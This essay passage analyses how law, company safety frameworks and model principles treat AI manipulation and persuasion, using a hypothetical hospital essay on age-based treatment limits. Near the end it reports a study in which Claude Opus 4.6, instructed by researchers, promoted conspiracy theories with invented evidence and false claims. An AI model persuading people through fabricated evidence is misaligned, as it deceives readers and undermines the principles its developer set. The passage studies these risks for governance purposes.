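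The hospital essay could meet some of these conditions. It might lead the committee to a decision it would not have made otherwise, and deaths among patients would count because the harm needn't fall on the readers. But an essay that sincerely sets out its premises and reasons uses none of the banned techniques. A lawyer might object to an opening about a six-year-old waiting for a bed, but human advocates often use such examples. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, but this ban protects elderly people whom a system influences, not elderly patients who suffer because it influenced someone else.

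Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most capable models, signatories have to assess four major risks, including harmful manipulation. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code's description of harmful manipulation includes persuasion as well as deception, and covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

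A hospital committee might belong to that last group. However, the code covers the strategic distortion of beliefs, and a logically ordered essay written by malfunctioning software has no strategy behind it. The code also calls on developers to assess and reduce the risk from a model as a whole. This could lead a developer to measure how strongly its model persuades officials, but it doesn't require anyone to read any particular essay.

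### Thresholds set by companies

The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people who interact with it in certain high-stakes settings can be manipulated consistently, with large effects on what they think and do, and if the likely result is additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

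If a model reaches the threshold, the company must review its safeguards and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. The framework also recommends protecting such a model against theft, but only moderately, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society can defend itself.

The hospital's system would probably stay below this threshold. One hospital's policy is unlikely to count as harm on a severe scale, and readers of a static essay don't interact with its author. The framework also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, but nobody at the hospital asked for the essay. The underlying model might still meet the threshold if it could also sway thousands of people in conversation.

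It is less certain whether the company's tests would count such an essay as manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers instructed models to manipulate people, for instance in simulated investment decisions and in choices between dietary supplements. They measured how often the models tried manipulative tactics and how often those tactics worked. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, and the models were least effective on health. The health result is mildly reassuring for a hospital, but choosing a supplement is very different from deciding which patient gets a bed.

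King contrasts manipulation with beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest. The hospital essay is neither, because it uses facts and evidence but would harm the patients rather than the readers. A test that counts manipulative tactics in a transcript would find few in such a text.

Google DeepMind has continued to assess manipulation as a risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation among other areas, and Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a chapter on it that includes independent external testing. The later report's chapter on misuse safeguards has separate sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

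OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risk categories. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework, which it reserved for severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through other measures, such as its published principles for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its products and investigations of covert influence operations.

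This is a reasonable way to separate persuasion from biological weapons, since a society usually has time to answer a bad argument. But none of the alternatives would have caught the hospital essay. The essay is not part of a political campaign or covert operation, and deaths at one hospital would fall far below the framework's threshold for severe harm.

### Principles for the models themselves

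Published principles for a model's behaviour can apply to text that no law or threshold covers. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. A sincere essay would pass that test, but the constitution also says Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people at once.

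A system that followed this rule would probably still discuss age limits, but it would put the strongest objections next to the argument. Of these rules, this one is the most likely to change a sincere essay before anyone reads it. The doctors would get part of the written counter-argument from the start, though the same system would have chosen the objections.

The constitution gives Claude advice similar to Alexander's. If Claude is given a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one of its few absolute limits, it should refuse, even if it can't immediately answer the argument.

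A model may not follow its developer's principles. When Costello and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it did so in 97% of conversations, and 40.7% of its claims were false. An operator who wants one-sided essays may therefore get them from some models despite the developer's principles.

A rule about the hospital's conduct would be more dependable than any of these rules about text. If the law forbids hospitals from refusing treatment because of age alone, the policy is illegal no matter how good the essay is, and an inspector can enforce the law by checking who was turned away.
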